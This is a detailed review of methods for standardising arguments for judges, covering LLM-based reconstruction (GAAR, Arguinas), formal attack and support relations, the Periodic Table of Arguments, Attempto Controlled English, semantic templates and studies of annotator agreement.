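In one example, the argument is that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, and both prevent the development of a potential human being. GAAR's first list included general premises about any practice that prevents this development. The judge rejected them because they would also cover abstinence, which the speaker did not have in mind. The next version mentioned only contraception and abortion, and the judge accepted it.

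GAAR's instructions would probably also rule out "Every bridge built of batch-7 steel is unsafe", unless the speaker clearly meant every bridge. They suggest replacing such a premise with a conditional about the particular case, such as "If this bridge is built of batch-7 steel, it is unsafe." This rule could make reconstructions more uniform, but it leaves the judge with a premise that is hard to test separately from the conclusion.

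The abortion example also shows what pruning can remove. The speaker had said that the comparison with contraception was even closer for the morning-after pill. The solver deleted this claim because the proof did not need it, so a judge reading the final list would not see it, even if they would have found it more convincing than the general comparison.

GAAR can make any argument valid, however weak. When an argument is not deductive, GAAR adds a premise saying that if the evidence is true, so is the conclusion. In one reconstruction, a speaker argues against compulsory vaccination by citing a well-known doctor's opinion, and GAAR adds the premise that if the doctor holds this opinion, compulsory vaccination policies should be rejected. This makes the step valid, but a human reader still has to notice how weak the added premise is.

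Ryu and colleagues compared methods by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge which of two reconstructions was more faithful to the original. The table shows how often each alternative beat GAAR, excluding ties.

| Method | Valid reconstructions | Faithfulness comparisons won against GAAR |
|---|---|---|
| Engine from *ReviewScore* | 100% | 21.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, simple prompt, no extended reasoning | 59.2% | 44.6% |
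| GPT-5.2, simple prompt, most extended reasoning | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| GAAR | 100% | not applicable |

GAAR is much more faithful than the earlier engine, but only slightly more faithful than a strong model with a simple prompt. Its main advantage over such a model is validity, which the loop enforces. The feedback on faithfulness also matters, since a version without it won only 25.3% of comparisons against the full system.

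A human expert checked the automatic evaluation and found that 207 of 209 translations into logic were correct, as were 89.5% of the faithfulness judgments. This is more reassuring about the translations than about faithfulness, because one expert's agreement with a model does not show whether several experts would agree with one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote GAAR's reconstructions, so it was partly judging its own work.

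The instructions were also inconsistent about charitable readings. Both judges were supposed to measure faithfulness, but the instructions told the judge inside the loop to prefer the strongest sensible reading and the judge in the evaluation not to reward a more charitable version.

Ryu and colleagues used GAAR to build Arguinas, a dataset of 3,175 reconstructed arguments. The arguments come from debating handbooks, a debate website, newspaper opinion pieces, an existing collection of persuasive texts and language models. The average argument is 270 words long and has about eight premises, of which 41% are implicit. A judge reading a typical list of premises would see about three that the speaker never stated.

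Training on Arguinas raised the share of valid reconstructions from 25.8% for Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning to 95.0% for a model of the same size. But Qwen3-8B won 64.0% of the faithfulness comparisons between the two. The evaluation may have favoured it, because the instructions penalised premises that repaired a gap in the original argument. Even so, the gain in validity does not show that the trained model followed the speakers more closely.

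The researchers also tested whether learning to reconstruct arguments helped models with seven other tasks, including legal reasoning and comparing the quality of two arguments. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on Arguinas first and then on each task. It scored between 0.3 and 8.2 points higher on every task than when it was trained on the task alone. It scored lower on every task when free-form analyses of arguments replaced Arguinas in the first stage. This suggests that the list format helps models learn, although a different model wrote the free-form analyses, so their quality may explain some of the difference. None of these tests measured whether people reach more consistent verdicts after reading the lists.

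GAAR checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises and estimates whether the reconstructed argument matches the original. A human reader still has to decide whether the premises are true, whether the speaker meant the added ones, and whether another reconstruction would be equally fair.

### Attack and support as logical relations

So far, each list has contained a single argument. A debate also depends on how arguments affect one another, and formal logic can make these relations checkable. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2020), in *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca*, define them as follows:

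- One argument attacks another if its conclusion is inconsistent with the other's premises.
- One argument supports another if its conclusion implies one of the other's premises.

Two arguments can also jointly attack or support a third. Under this definition, the safe bridge in the warm port attacks the first analyst's list but not the second's. Software could confirm this once someone had written both lists as formulas.

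Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use higher-order logic, which allows general statements about properties and relations as well as objects. This lets them define other logics inside it, including logics of possibility and necessity, and compare arguments written in different logics. They work in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. One of its tools searches for a counterexample, a situation in which the premises are true but the conclusion is false, while others search for a proof.

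The test case for the method was part of a debate about climate engineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the Earth's climate. One argument is that stopping such a project abruptly could cause a catastrophe. This is meant to support the claim that climate engineering is wrong, but the software found a counterexample to that inference. The inference was provable only with the added premise that climate engineering is wrong if it might be catastrophic.

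An attack in the same debate had a similar gap. Critics of climate engineering say that irreversible interventions are wrong, and defenders reply that other measures to prevent climate change are also irreversible. These claims do not contradict each other, since someone could accept both and conclude that the other measures are wrong too. The reply becomes an attack only with the added premise that those measures are not wrong.

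The researchers tested four relations of support and three of attack, and all seven needed an extra premise. Finding these premises is probably the method's main benefit for a judge, because each is a point that the debaters had taken for granted and that an opponent could now dispute.

Sometimes the missing assumption is about logic. One argument has two premises: society might lose control of the technology, and if it did, a catastrophe would be possible. Strictly, these premises show only that a catastrophe might be possible. To conclude that one is possible, the researchers had to assume that whatever is possibly possible is possible. Most judges would accept this assumption without noticing it, but a different analyst might not make it.

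The strict definition of attack also fits some ordinary objections badly. In *Classifying Argumentative Relations Using Logical Mechanisms and Argumentation Schemes*, Jo, Bang and colleagues (2021) point out that an attacking statement often contradicts only part of a claim. For example, "Meat is healthy" is an objection to "Vegan diets are healthy", but both can be true. Their system estimates the probability of an attack from several clues, including factual conflict, opposing attitudes, and cause and effect. It can therefore recognise looser objections, but it doesn't prove that they are attacks.

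Formal proof requires a lot of human work. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller translated the arguments into logic and worked out the missing premises by hand. The software then tested whether those premises were consistent and sufficient, but it could not determine whether they were true.

They also relied on an existing map of the debate and changed it in two places. In the original map, the claim that irreversible interventions are wrong supported the claim that climate engineering is irreversible. They instead had the two claims jointly support the claim that climate engineering is wrong, and they redirected one of the attacks. They argue that their version better matches the original descriptions of the arguments. The software could verify the relations in the new version once the extra premises were in place, but a person still had to read the text to decide which map was more faithful.

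## Normal forms and controlled language for arguments

Argument reconstruction produces a list of premises and a conclusion, but each can be any English sentence. One analyst may write "This bridge meets severe cold" and another "It freezes hard where the bridge stands". A reader has to notice that the two sentences mean the same thing, and software may miss it. A normal form fixes the grammar of each statement, so that every argument of one kind follows the same sentence pattern.

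### Four sentence patterns

Jean Wagemans of the University of Amsterdam built the Periodic Table of Arguments, a classification of argument types, around such patterns and has revised it several times since 2016. *Two-Tier Fallacy Theory* (Hinton and Wagemans, 2025) describes a version in which an argument has exactly one premise and one conclusion, each of which attributes a predicate to a subject. In "The bridge is unsafe", the subject is "the bridge" and the predicate is "is unsafe".

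Which parts the premise and the conclusion share determines the form of the argument. The examples are theirs, slightly shortened.

| Form | Pattern | Example | What the lever connects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | a is X because a is Y | This book is great because it was written by Javier Marías | Y with X |
| Beta | a is X because b is X | Mars is inhabited because Earth is inhabited | b with a |
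| Gamma | a is X because b is Y | Self-control is good because a hot temper is bad | b with a, and Y with X |
| Delta | q [is A] because q is Z | The economy has grown because the Prime Minister said so | Z with A |

Here a and b are subjects; X, Y and Z are predicates; and q is a whole statement. The A in the delta form means "acceptable" and is in brackets because speakers rarely say it.

The lever is a statement of how the premise makes the conclusion more acceptable. Speakers usually leave it out, and a traditional reconstruction would add a connecting premise in its place. The Periodic Table does not include connecting premises. In *Why missing premises can be missed*, Wagemans proposes that the analyst first identify the type of argument and then use that type to formulate the lever.

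For alpha arguments, the analyst also classifies each statement as fact, value or policy. A statement of fact describes a state of affairs that someone could observe or imagine, so even a false statement such as "This unicorn has three wings" counts. A statement of value makes a judgement based on a definition or criteria, and a statement of policy advocates an action. The argument about the book has a statement of value as its conclusion and a statement of fact as its premise, which Wagemans abbreviates as VF.

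The 2025 version classifies the remaining forms differently. It classifies beta arguments by whether their statements are singular, particular or universal, gamma arguments by whether the subjects and the predicates are related by identity or by difference, and delta arguments by whether the premise is in the first, second or third person. Earlier versions applied fact, value and policy to all four forms and gave the gamma pattern as "q is true because r is true". Labels in studies from different years are therefore not always comparable.

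### The identification procedure in six steps

The Argument Type Identification Procedure is Wagemans' manual for finding an argument's type. The analyst puts the argument in standard form (steps 1 and 2), works out its characteristics (steps 3 to 5) and names its type (step 6). The table shows these steps applied to the argument about the bridge made of batch-7 steel and to an appeal to authority with the same conclusion.

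| Step | "The bridge is unsafe because it is built of batch-7 steel" | "According to the city engineer, the bridge is unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Label the parts | Conclusion: the bridge is unsafe. Premise: it is built of batch-7 steel | Conclusion: the bridge is unsafe. Premise: the city engineer said so |
| 2. Rewrite in standard form | The bridge (a) is unsafe (X) because the bridge (a) is built of batch-7 steel (Y) | The bridge is unsafe (q) [is acceptable (A)] because that (q) was said by the city engineer (Z) |
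| 3. Find the form | Alpha: same subject, different predicates | Delta: the whole conclusion is the subject of the premise |
| 4. Classify the content | Value supported by fact (VF) | Third person |
| 5. Formulate the lever | Being built of batch-7 steel is a criterion for being unsafe | Being said by the city engineer makes the claim authoritative |
| 6. Name the type | Argument from criterion | Argument from authority |

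Step 5 leaves analysts less freedom than an ordinary reconstruction does. Under this step, the two analysts who completed the steel argument with different premises would both build the lever from two phrases already in the text.

The judges would still have to assess the argument. Once it has been identified, Hinton and Wagemans use a set of questions to evaluate it, including whether the premise is true and whether the lever gives the conclusion enough support. For the bridge, the second question is whether being built of batch-7 steel is a relevant and sufficient criterion for being unsafe. Two judges may answer it differently and reach different verdicts, but they would at least be disagreeing about the same question.

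To assess the city engineer's argument, a judge needs to know whether the engineer really made the claim and is competent to make it, but does not need an opinion about steel. If one debater relied on the engineer and the other replied with facts about the steel, the two labels would make it easy to see that the reply did not address the engineer's authority.

Hinton and Wagemans insist that analysts identify an argument's type before judging it. They object to the usual method of matching arguments by resemblance to a catalogue of named types, because nobody has specified how much an argument can differ from a type and still count as an example of it. They also expect analysts using this method to favour the type whose typical weakness they already suspect in the argument.

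Some steps in the procedure still require judgement. At step 4, "unsafe" looks like a value, but an engineer who defines it by a legal load limit could call it a fact. The lever would then be a cause instead of a criterion. *Annotating Argument Schemes* (Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar case from a 2016 US presidential debate. Donald Trump said that Hillary Clinton "has the man that set up the illegal server taking the Fifth Amendment". One annotator classified this as a fact and another as a value, depending on whether the refusal to testify or the word "illegal" seemed more important.

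Step 5 can also have more than one reasonable result. Hinton and Wagemans choose "effect" as the lever in the argument that a driver was going too fast because he left rubber on the road. Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan (2024), in *Beyond Recognising Entailment*, label an almost identical argument about a speeding car as an argument from sign. So researchers who know the system well can still give the same argument different names.

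The rewriting in step 2 is most likely to change what the speaker meant. For example, Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan change the claim "All humans should be vegan" to "Veganism should be upheld by all humans" so that it has the same subject as its supporting statement, that veganism reduces suffering. The two versions are close in meaning, but someone could uphold veganism by campaigning for it and still eat meat.

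In another of their examples, the speaker says that vampires are sentient and intelligent, "which makes harming them immoral". They rewrite this as a beta argument: killing vampires is immoral because killing sentient and intelligent creatures is immoral. The rewrite changes "harming" to "killing" and moves the speaker's premise, that vampires are sentient and intelligent, into the lever. An alpha version could have kept it as the premise: "Vampires are wrong to harm because vampires are sentient and intelligent." A judge who doubts that vampires are sentient would call the alpha version's premise false, but would accept the beta version's premise and object to its lever.

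### Analysing the grammar of each statement

The Periodic Table treats each subject and predicate as a single block. In *Annotation with adpositional argumentation*, Gobbo, Benini and Wagemans also analyse the words inside the blocks. They draw each sentence as a tree. Every branching joins an expression to one that depends on it, and records how the two are related. The main verb governs the statement, and the participants it requires go below it, along with any optional details, such as place and manner. The analyst then labels the parts that matter to the argument, including its premise, subject and type.

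Their main example is an argument that a suspect was driving fast because he left a long trace of rubber on the road. The phrase "on the road" is grammatically optional, but an opponent could attack the argument there, since the inference might fail if the road was rough. The tree can also show what the speaker left out, such as the vehicle. Driving involves a vehicle as well as a driver, and strictly speaking the vehicle left the rubber.

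The same attention to detail would help with the bridge. "Built of batch-7 steel" could describe the whole structure or only the handrails, and the difference matters a lot for safety. A judge would not see this ambiguity from the alpha pattern alone.

Gobbo and colleagues give four requirements for a method that would lead annotators to agree closely:

1. Annotators write each premise and conclusion in a normal form, following a step-by-step procedure with explicit constraints.
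2. The procedure lets them classify arguments in a system that covers every type known to argumentation theory and is flexible enough for new material.
3. They can pick out the meaningful parts of the text and hide linguistic details they do not need.
4. The result keeps the information about wording and use that matters for evaluating the argument, in a form precise enough for software.

Gobbo and colleagues argue for these requirements but acknowledge that their method still needs experimental validation. The third and fourth requirements can conflict. One annotator might hide "on the road" as a detail while another keeps it after noticing that the argument depends on it, even if both understand the sentence in the same way.

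Drawing the trees takes a long time and requires highly skilled annotators. That effort is acceptable for building the reference collection Gobbo and colleagues wanted, a set of carefully analysed texts for developing software. It would be hard to justify for every statement in every debate unless software drew most of the trees.

### Attempto Controlled English

A controlled language restricts the grammar of whole texts, and often their vocabulary, to reduce ambiguity. A well-known example is Attempto Controlled English (ACE), which Norbert Fuchs and colleagues at the University of Zurich began developing in the 1990s. ACE is a small subset of English. Writers use the present tense, put a word such as "a", "the" or "every" before a singular countable noun, and form longer sentences from a limited set of constructions, such as "if... then" and relative clauses.

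When an ACE sentence would have several meanings in ordinary English, fixed rules select one. For example, a phrase beginning with "with" modifies the verb, so in "An engineer inspects a bridge with a camera", the engineer uses the camera. A writer who means that the camera is on the bridge has to write "An engineer inspects a bridge that has a camera."

Software translates the text into a logical notation, which other programs can use to check what follows from the text. It also turns the logic back into a paraphrase, so that the writer can see how the software interpreted the text and correct any mistake.

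Suppose a debater writes, "All old bridges are not safe." This could mean that no old bridge is safe, or only that some old bridges are unsafe. In ACE, the debater has to choose between two sentences, one for each meaning.

| Intended meaning | ACE sentence | Logical form | Paraphrase, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No old bridge is safe | Every old bridge is not safe. | ∀x((Old(x) ∧ Bridge(x)) → ¬Safe(x)) | If there is an old bridge X1 then it is false that X1 is safe. |
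| At least one old bridge is unsafe | It is false that every old bridge is safe. | ¬∀x((Old(x) ∧ Bridge(x)) → Safe(x)) | It is false that if there is an old bridge X1 then X1 is safe. |

The symbol ∀x means "for every x", and ¬ means "not". An opponent who finds one safe old bridge refutes the first claim but not the second. Two judges reading the original sentence could disagree about whether the opponent had won the point, and the debater could switch to the weaker meaning after hearing the reply. A debater who has committed to one of the ACE sentences can no longer switch meanings in this way.

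The benefit depends on whether judges see the ACE text or its paraphrase. Judges who have not learned ACE's rules will read it as ordinary English, so "Every old bridge is not safe" will still be ambiguous to them. The paraphrase is clumsier but much harder to misread, so it would be better for untrained judges.

The rules also do not define words such as "safe" or "old", so a debater could still switch between two senses of a word, as in the debate about counting primes. Hinton and Wagemans ask about unclear words during evaluation. For example, "This book is great" could mean that the book is important to the literary canon or that it is enjoyable, and the analyst may have to rewrite the argument once the meaning is clear.

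### Semantic templates

A lighter approach standardises only the connection between two statements. It uses semantic templates, which are fixed phrases that make sense between two statements only if they are related in a certain way. For example, an annotator can test whether one statement gives a reason for an action by inserting "and this should be done because".

The phrase "and this should be done because" makes sense in "The city should close the bridge, and this should be done because its steel fails in severe cold." It does not make sense if the two statements are swapped, so it also shows which one is the conclusion. Templates for claims of fact can use other phrases, such as "and we know this because".

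These longer phrases are useful because the word "because" can introduce either a cause or a reason for believing something. "The bridge closed because its steel cracked" usually explains a closure that nobody disputes. "The bridge closed, and we know this because its steel cracked" sounds odd, which suggests the original is an explanation, not an argument. The same phrase sounds natural in "The suspect was driving fast, and we know this because there was rubber on the road."

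People probably need much less training to use templates than to use the Periodic Table or ACE, and templates keep the speaker's wording. But templates can lead people to see an argument where the speaker intended none. For example, "The city should close the bridge. A new ferry opens in May" fits a template, although the second sentence may just be news.

Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan took pairs of statements from Kialo, a debating website where users post points meant to support each claim. They found no obvious argument in 54 of about 550 pairs. An annotator using a template might have convinced themselves that some of these pairs did contain an argument.

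### Arguments that do not fit the patterns

Of the 486 arguments that Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan's annotators classified, 331 had the alpha form, 105 gamma, 42 beta and 8 delta. The annotators found no suitable lever in the table for about 15% of the 486. This was most common among gamma arguments, where 48 of the 105 had no lever, compared with 24 of the 331 alpha arguments.

The gamma form is the least informative because its premise and conclusion share neither a subject nor a predicate. Gobbo and colleagues called it a *receptaculum ignorantiae*, or receptacle of ignorance. Annotators can also choose gamma for arguments that belong under another form. They disagreed about the form mostly because some thought two phrases referred to the same thing and chose alpha or beta, while others did not and chose gamma.

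Spoken debate is even harder to classify. Visser and colleagues applied an earlier version of the Periodic Table to 505 inferences from the first debate between Clinton and Trump, and could not classify 85 of them (17%). For 73 inferences, the annotators could not determine whether the two statements shared a subject or a predicate. With the philosopher Douglas Walton's catalogue of 60 argument types, which does not depend on sentence patterns, they left only 14 inferences unclassified.

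Visser and colleagues expected clearer guidelines to help, because theirs had included no instructions for identifying gamma arguments. Speakers also caused difficulty by interrupting each other and leaving sentences unfinished. One of Trump's arguments, for example, contains the words "Trump was definitely—because if you read his article, there's no doubt." This would be less of a problem with AI debaters, because they write complete sentences.

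Complete sentences do not solve the problem of linked premises, which support a conclusion only in combination. One version of the bridge argument relies on two such premises. The Periodic Table allows only one premise per argument, so the analyst has to write:

- The bridge is unsafe because batch-7 steel fails in severe cold.
- The bridge is unsafe because the bridge meets severe cold.

A judge could reasonably reject both arguments, because the steel's weakness does not matter if the bridge stands somewhere warm, and plenty of bridges are safe in the cold. Hinton and Wagemans hold that analysts can build linked and other complex structures out of minimal arguments. But their evaluation covers one premise at a time, and they do not intend it to settle the wider question.

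Long chains of evidence can instead make judges overconfident. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being correct if the earlier ones are. The whole chain has only about a 60% chance of being correct (0.95¹⁰). A judge who reads ten short arguments and finds each one acceptable could easily end up more confident than that.

Standardising hedges also takes care. "The bridge is probably unsafe" fits the alpha pattern if the analyst treats "is probably unsafe" as the predicate. But an earlier version of the identification procedure has analysts remove expressions of the speaker's attitude, such as "we believe that", and some analysts might remove "probably" too. A debater who was 60% sure would then appear certain, and judges would be giving their confidence in a stronger claim than the debater made. ACE has words for possibility and necessity, such as "can" and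 "must", but its translation into logic provides no way to reason from a probability such as 70%.

### The work of writing and reading

Hinton and Wagemans admit that their procedures are complicated and take training and practice. Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan's three non-expert annotators studied written material and attended a two-hour seminar with worked examples. They then annotated practice sets of ten arguments and discussed their mistakes with an expert between rounds. The researchers also built software that splits the classification into smaller decisions.

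Language models could take over much of this work. Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan asked models to rewrite alpha arguments by filling in a, X and Y, then measured how closely the wording matched an expert's version on a scale from 0 to 100. FLAN-T5, which they had trained on the task, scored 72, while the best non-expert human scored 79. Llama 2 scored 42 after training and sometimes produced nonsense in the correct format.

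Both models are several generations old, and current ones would probably do better. But word overlap is a poor measure of whether a rewritten argument is faithful to the original, because replacing "harming" with "killing" changes only one word and would barely affect the score.

Judges also have to read the result, and the delta form is especially wordy because it repeats the whole conclusion. Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan's example, in which Einstein supposedly said that people use only 10% of their brains, grows from 10 words to 21 when rewritten. If every argument grew this much, a 150-word turn like those Khan and colleagues used would fit only about 70 words of the original text.

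## How well trained analysts agree on an argument's structure

Argument reconstruction, the Periodic Table of Arguments and semantic templates can standardise arguments only if different people who apply them produce the same analysis. Computational linguists often test for such agreement, because they train software on texts that people have labelled by hand, and inconsistent labels make poor training data. At least two people, called annotators, label the same texts independently, and the researchers measure how well the labels match, usually with kappa or alpha, which correct for matches expected by chance.

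### Claims, premises and the links between them

In *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, Stab and Gurevych (2016) collected 402 English essays from an online forum where students ask for feedback on their writing. Three annotators labelled 80 of them. One had worked on an earlier version of the study, and the other two learned the task by reading 31 pages of guidelines on their own.

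The annotators first marked each essay's major claim (the writer's position on the topic), the claims for and against it, and the premises. The team then merged their labels into one list of components, and each annotator linked every premise to the claim or premise it supports or attacks.

| What the annotators marked | Unit compared | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major claim | Sentence (1,441) | 97.9% | 0.88 |
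| Claim | Sentence (1,441) | 88.9% | 0.64 |
| Premise | Sentence (1,441) | 91.6% | 0.83 |
| Support | Pair of components in one paragraph (4,922) | 92.3% | 0.71 |
| Attack | Pair of components in one paragraph (4,922) | 99.6% | 0.74 |

Major claims were easy to find because they usually appear in the introduction or conclusion, but ordinary claims were much harder. When at least one of two annotators marked a sentence as containing a claim, both did so only about half the time. They mostly confused claims with premises. One annotator often labelled a whole sentence as a claim when it also contained a premise.

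Raw agreement on links overstates how well the annotators agreed, because most pairs of components have no link. The annotators marked 18.4% of pairs as support and 0.9% as attack. The kappas imply that people marking pairs at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 74% of pairs for support and 98% for attack. When at least one of two annotators marked a pair as support, both did about 60% of the time. They agreed less about where a premise belonged in paragraphs with several claims or with chains of premises, which are common in debates.

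Wambsganss, Niklaus and colleagues (2020), in *A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German*, used a similar method on students' reviews of one another's business models. Three native speakers worked from 15 pages of guidelines and attended several training sessions and three workshops to resolve their disagreements. On 50 reviews, alpha was 0.57 for claims and premises and 0.49 for the links between them. Two of the three essay annotators had less training, so the lower scores on the reviews may be due more to the texts than to the training. Students usually learn to write essays by stating a claim and then supporting it, which makes the structure easier to identify.

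### Walton's schemes and the Periodic Table

After finding an argument's premise and conclusion, an analyst still has to identify the type of argument that connects them. An argument scheme is a named type of argument, such as argument from analogy or from expert opinion. Douglas Walton collected schemes from everyday argument and gave each one a set of critical questions for testing it. For an argument from expert opinion, one question is whether the person is an expert in the relevant field. A 2008 book by Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno describes 60 main schemes in three broad groups: types of reasoning, arguments that rely on a source, and arguments that apply a rule to a case.

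Visser and colleagues measured agreement for both this catalogue and the Periodic Table on the Clinton-Trump debate. Two annotators trained in argument analysis each classified 55% of the 505 inferences under both systems, so both independently labelled about 50 of them. For Walton's schemes, the annotators used a decision tree of yes-or-no questions, which the researchers later developed into a full key. An analyst using the key reaches "argument from popular opinion" by deciding that the argument relies on a source, that it concerns the source's opinion, that the opinion already exists and that the source is a group of people.

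| What the annotators decided | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Walton's scheme (60 options, or none) | 0.72 |
| Final type in the Periodic Table (36 options, or none) | 0.69 |
| Whether the premise and conclusion share a subject or a predicate | 0.85 |
| Whether each statement is one of fact, value or policy | 0.78 |
| Whether the argument is first-order or second-order | 0.66 |

An argument is second-order if, for example, its premise is that somebody said the conclusion.

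The annotators agreed about equally well with either system. If the doubly labelled inferences had the same mix of types as the whole debate, the annotators agreed on about 74% of them with Walton's schemes and 72% with the Periodic Table. In a sample this small, the difference is about one inference, and each kappa has a margin of error of roughly ±0.13.

The lowest score in the table, a kappa of 0.66, depends on even fewer cases. The annotators agreed on whether an inference was first-order or second-order 98% of the time, but only 11 of the 505 inferences were second-order. The formula gives 0.66 if the annotators agreed that one argument in the sample was second-order and disagreed about one other. In that case, kappa would have been 1 without the disagreement and about 0.48 with a second one.

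With Walton's schemes, the annotators had trouble separating practical reasoning, which recommends an action as a means to a goal, from argument from values. When Clinton said that taxes on the wealthy would pay for her proposals and that it was time the wealthy paid their fair share, one annotator chose practical reasoning and the other chose argument from values. Walton's catalogue has a subtype that combines the two, but the annotators could use only the main schemes. With the Periodic Table, they had the most trouble telling statements of value from statements of fact.

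These confusions could matter to a judge because the label determines which questions to ask. For Clinton's argument, a judge would ask whether the tax would raise enough money under the first label, and whether the tax was fair under the second.

The sample also provides little evidence about rare schemes. Only 38 of the 60 schemes occurred in the debate. In an earlier report on the same annotations, *Revisiting Computational Models of Argument Schemes*, Visser, Lawrence and colleagues point out that argument from expert opinion occurred only three times, although scholars write about it a lot. AI debaters who cite sources would probably use it much more often.

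Before the annotators started, four other people had divided the transcript into statements and marked which ones supported which, with a kappa of 0.61 on a sample. The scores of about 0.7 measure agreement only on the last step, so two analysts who started from the raw transcript would probably agree less often.

### Whether one argument attacks another

In *Towards a Benchmark of Natural Language Arguments*, Cabrio and Villata (2014) started with the attacks and supports between whole arguments by users of the debating websites Debatepedia and ProCon, then used formal rules to generate more attacks. One rule is that if argument A supports B, and B attacks C, then A attacks C. Two annotators with linguistic training judged whether each of 80 generated pairs was a real attack or two unrelated arguments, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.77.

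For pairs that both annotators had called attacks, they also decided whether the two arguments contradicted each other, with a kappa of 0.71. This figure excludes every pair on which they had disagreed at the first step, so it probably overstates how well they would agree if they made both decisions about every pair.

In one generated pair, the statement that chewing coca gives an energy boost was meant to attack the statement that coca can be classified as a narcotic. The annotators rejected this pair because the statements concern different issues. After discussing their disagreements, they rejected 119 of the 463 generated pairs (26%). Only 151 of the 344 attacks they accepted were contradictions. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's strict definition, which requires an attack to produce a logical inconsistency, could therefore miss more than half of the attacks the annotators accepted.

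The annotators had an easier task than someone reading a debate transcript, because the researchers had already chosen which arguments to compare. Cabrio and Villata also used the script of *Twelve Angry Men*, a play about a jury, and edited the jurors' lines before annotation so that each made sense by itself. In one line, for example, they replaced "that" with the statement it referred to. Kappa was 0.74 on 40 pairs. Editing the lines is a mild form of standardisation and may have raised agreement, but they did not measure agreement on the original lines.

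### Revising the guidelines and measuring again

A better test of a procedure is to change it and see whether agreement improves. Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2016), in *Towards Feasible Guidelines for the Annotation of Argument Schemes*, began with nine graduate students who had no background in linguistics or argumentation and whose only training was written guidelines. Three students labelled each of 302 links of support in 30 persuasive essays from Stab and Gurevych's earlier collection, choosing one of eight types, such as cause, analogy or authority, or "no argument". Fleiss' kappa was 0.1, and pairs of students chose the same label only 26% of the time.

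The researchers then rewrote the guidelines. They removed verbal clues that pointed to more than one type, such as "should", which had been listed for two. They also added example rules of inference and warned that some of the supposed links were not arguments. Two non-experts with two hours of training and one expert applied the new guidelines to the ten essays with the lowest initial agreement. Kappa on those essays rose from −0.01 to 0.31.

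Part of this gain may be regression to the mean. An essay can rank among the worst ten because it is difficult or because its three annotators happened to disagree a lot, and such bad luck is unlikely to recur. If all 30 essays had been equally difficult, the worst ten would have scored about 0.1 on average when similar annotators repeated the task with the old guidelines. Regression would then explain 0.11 of the 0.32 gain, or less if the ten essays were more difficult than the rest. Visser and colleagues' review of earlier studies gives the starting point as 0.1, but that score covers all 30 essays, which hides the problem.

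The remaining gain of at least 0.2 is probably real, but the guidelines, the amount of training and the annotators all changed together, so any of these could have contributed. To isolate the effect of the guidelines, the researchers could have trained two groups equally, one on the old version and one on the new, and had both label the same randomly chosen essays.

Agreement on "no argument" also rose from 15% of all matching labels in the first round to 45% in the second. One supposed claim only restated the writer's position, and some premises supported nothing unless the annotator added a neighbouring clause. The original annotators had reached a kappa of 0.8 when marking these links of support and attack, so close agreement within one group does not guarantee that later annotators will accept its analysis.

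In *Increasing Argument Annotation Reproducibility by Using Inter-annotator Agreement to Improve Guidelines*, Teruel, Cardellino and colleagues (2018) studied how consistently annotators labelled arguments in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Four annotators trained together on one judgment, then two pairs of them worked independently. They agreed well on whether a sentence contained part of an argument (kappa 0.77 to 0.84), but less well on whether that part was a major claim, a claim or a premise (0.48 for one pair and 0.56 for the other). The two annotators in one pair never marked the same passage as a major claim. When the researchers merged major claims with claims, the kappas rose to 0.51 and 0.64.

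The increase in kappa does not show that the annotators had become more consistent, because the researchers recalculated it from the same labels. The researchers also wrote more detailed guidelines, for example on when a statement by the Court counts as a claim and when as a principle of law, but they did not report scores from annotators who used them.

Annotators had more trouble agreeing on the links between components. Even among components that both had identified, they agreed that a link existed in only 10% to 19% of cases. When they did agree on a link, they usually agreed on its type, such as support or attack.

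In *Developing an argument annotation scheme based on a semantic classification of arguments*, Kawaletz, Dorgeloh and colleagues (2022) tested semantic templates, such as "and this should be done because". Three or four people annotated each text, all of them opinion pieces about COVID-19 from *The New York Times*. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha that also compares where each marked passage begins and ends. It averaged 0.21 across 13 texts before the templates were introduced and 0.32 across 12 other texts afterwards. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13), and the second set of texts may have been easier.

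The annotators had discussed three of the first 13 texts intensively. Alpha averaged 0.31 for those three, almost the same as with the templates, and 0.18 for the other ten. Kawaletz and colleagues regard the three higher scores as biased by the discussion. That is a good reason not to count them as independent judgments, but talking through examples might still raise agreement by helping people apply a procedure in the same way.

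### Comparing scores across studies

These methods can't be ranked by their scores alone. Walton's schemes scored 0.72 and semantic templates 0.32, but Visser and colleagues' annotators classified arguments that other people had already found, while Kawaletz and colleagues' annotators had to find the arguments themselves. The two groups also worked on different texts and had different training.

The choice of statistic affects the agreement score even when the labels stay the same. Stab and Gurevych's annotators had a kappa of 0.64 for whether a sentence contained a claim. On the same annotations, an alpha that also measured agreement on the claim's exact boundaries was 0.52. The score also depends on whether easy cases are included. Stab and Gurevych's kappas for links were about 0.10 lower than in their previous study. They attribute the drop to leaving out links between claims and major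 claims, which are easy to identify.

They also list scores from other collections. Three experts reached a kappa of 0.83 on very short German texts, each containing a single argument with at most five components. In another project, annotators of German scientific articles reached 0.43. A scientific article contains many more statements that an annotator could link, so the lower score does not mean that the second group was less competent or had a worse method.

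Agreement scores are also harder to compare when studies use different numbers of categories. Suppose two annotators label 100 statements. They agree on 50 premises, but guess at random whether each of the other 50 is a claim or a major claim. On average they will agree on 75 statements, and kappa will be 0.6. Merging the two kinds of claim raises kappa to 1, although the annotators' judgements have not changed. A judge using the merged labels could no longer tell the debater's final answer from a step towards it.

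Merging categories raises chance agreement as well as observed agreement, so kappa rises only when annotators confuse the merged categories with each other especially often. When Musi and colleagues grouped their eight types of argument into three broad classes, agreement between any two annotators rose from 26% to 46%, but kappa did not change significantly.

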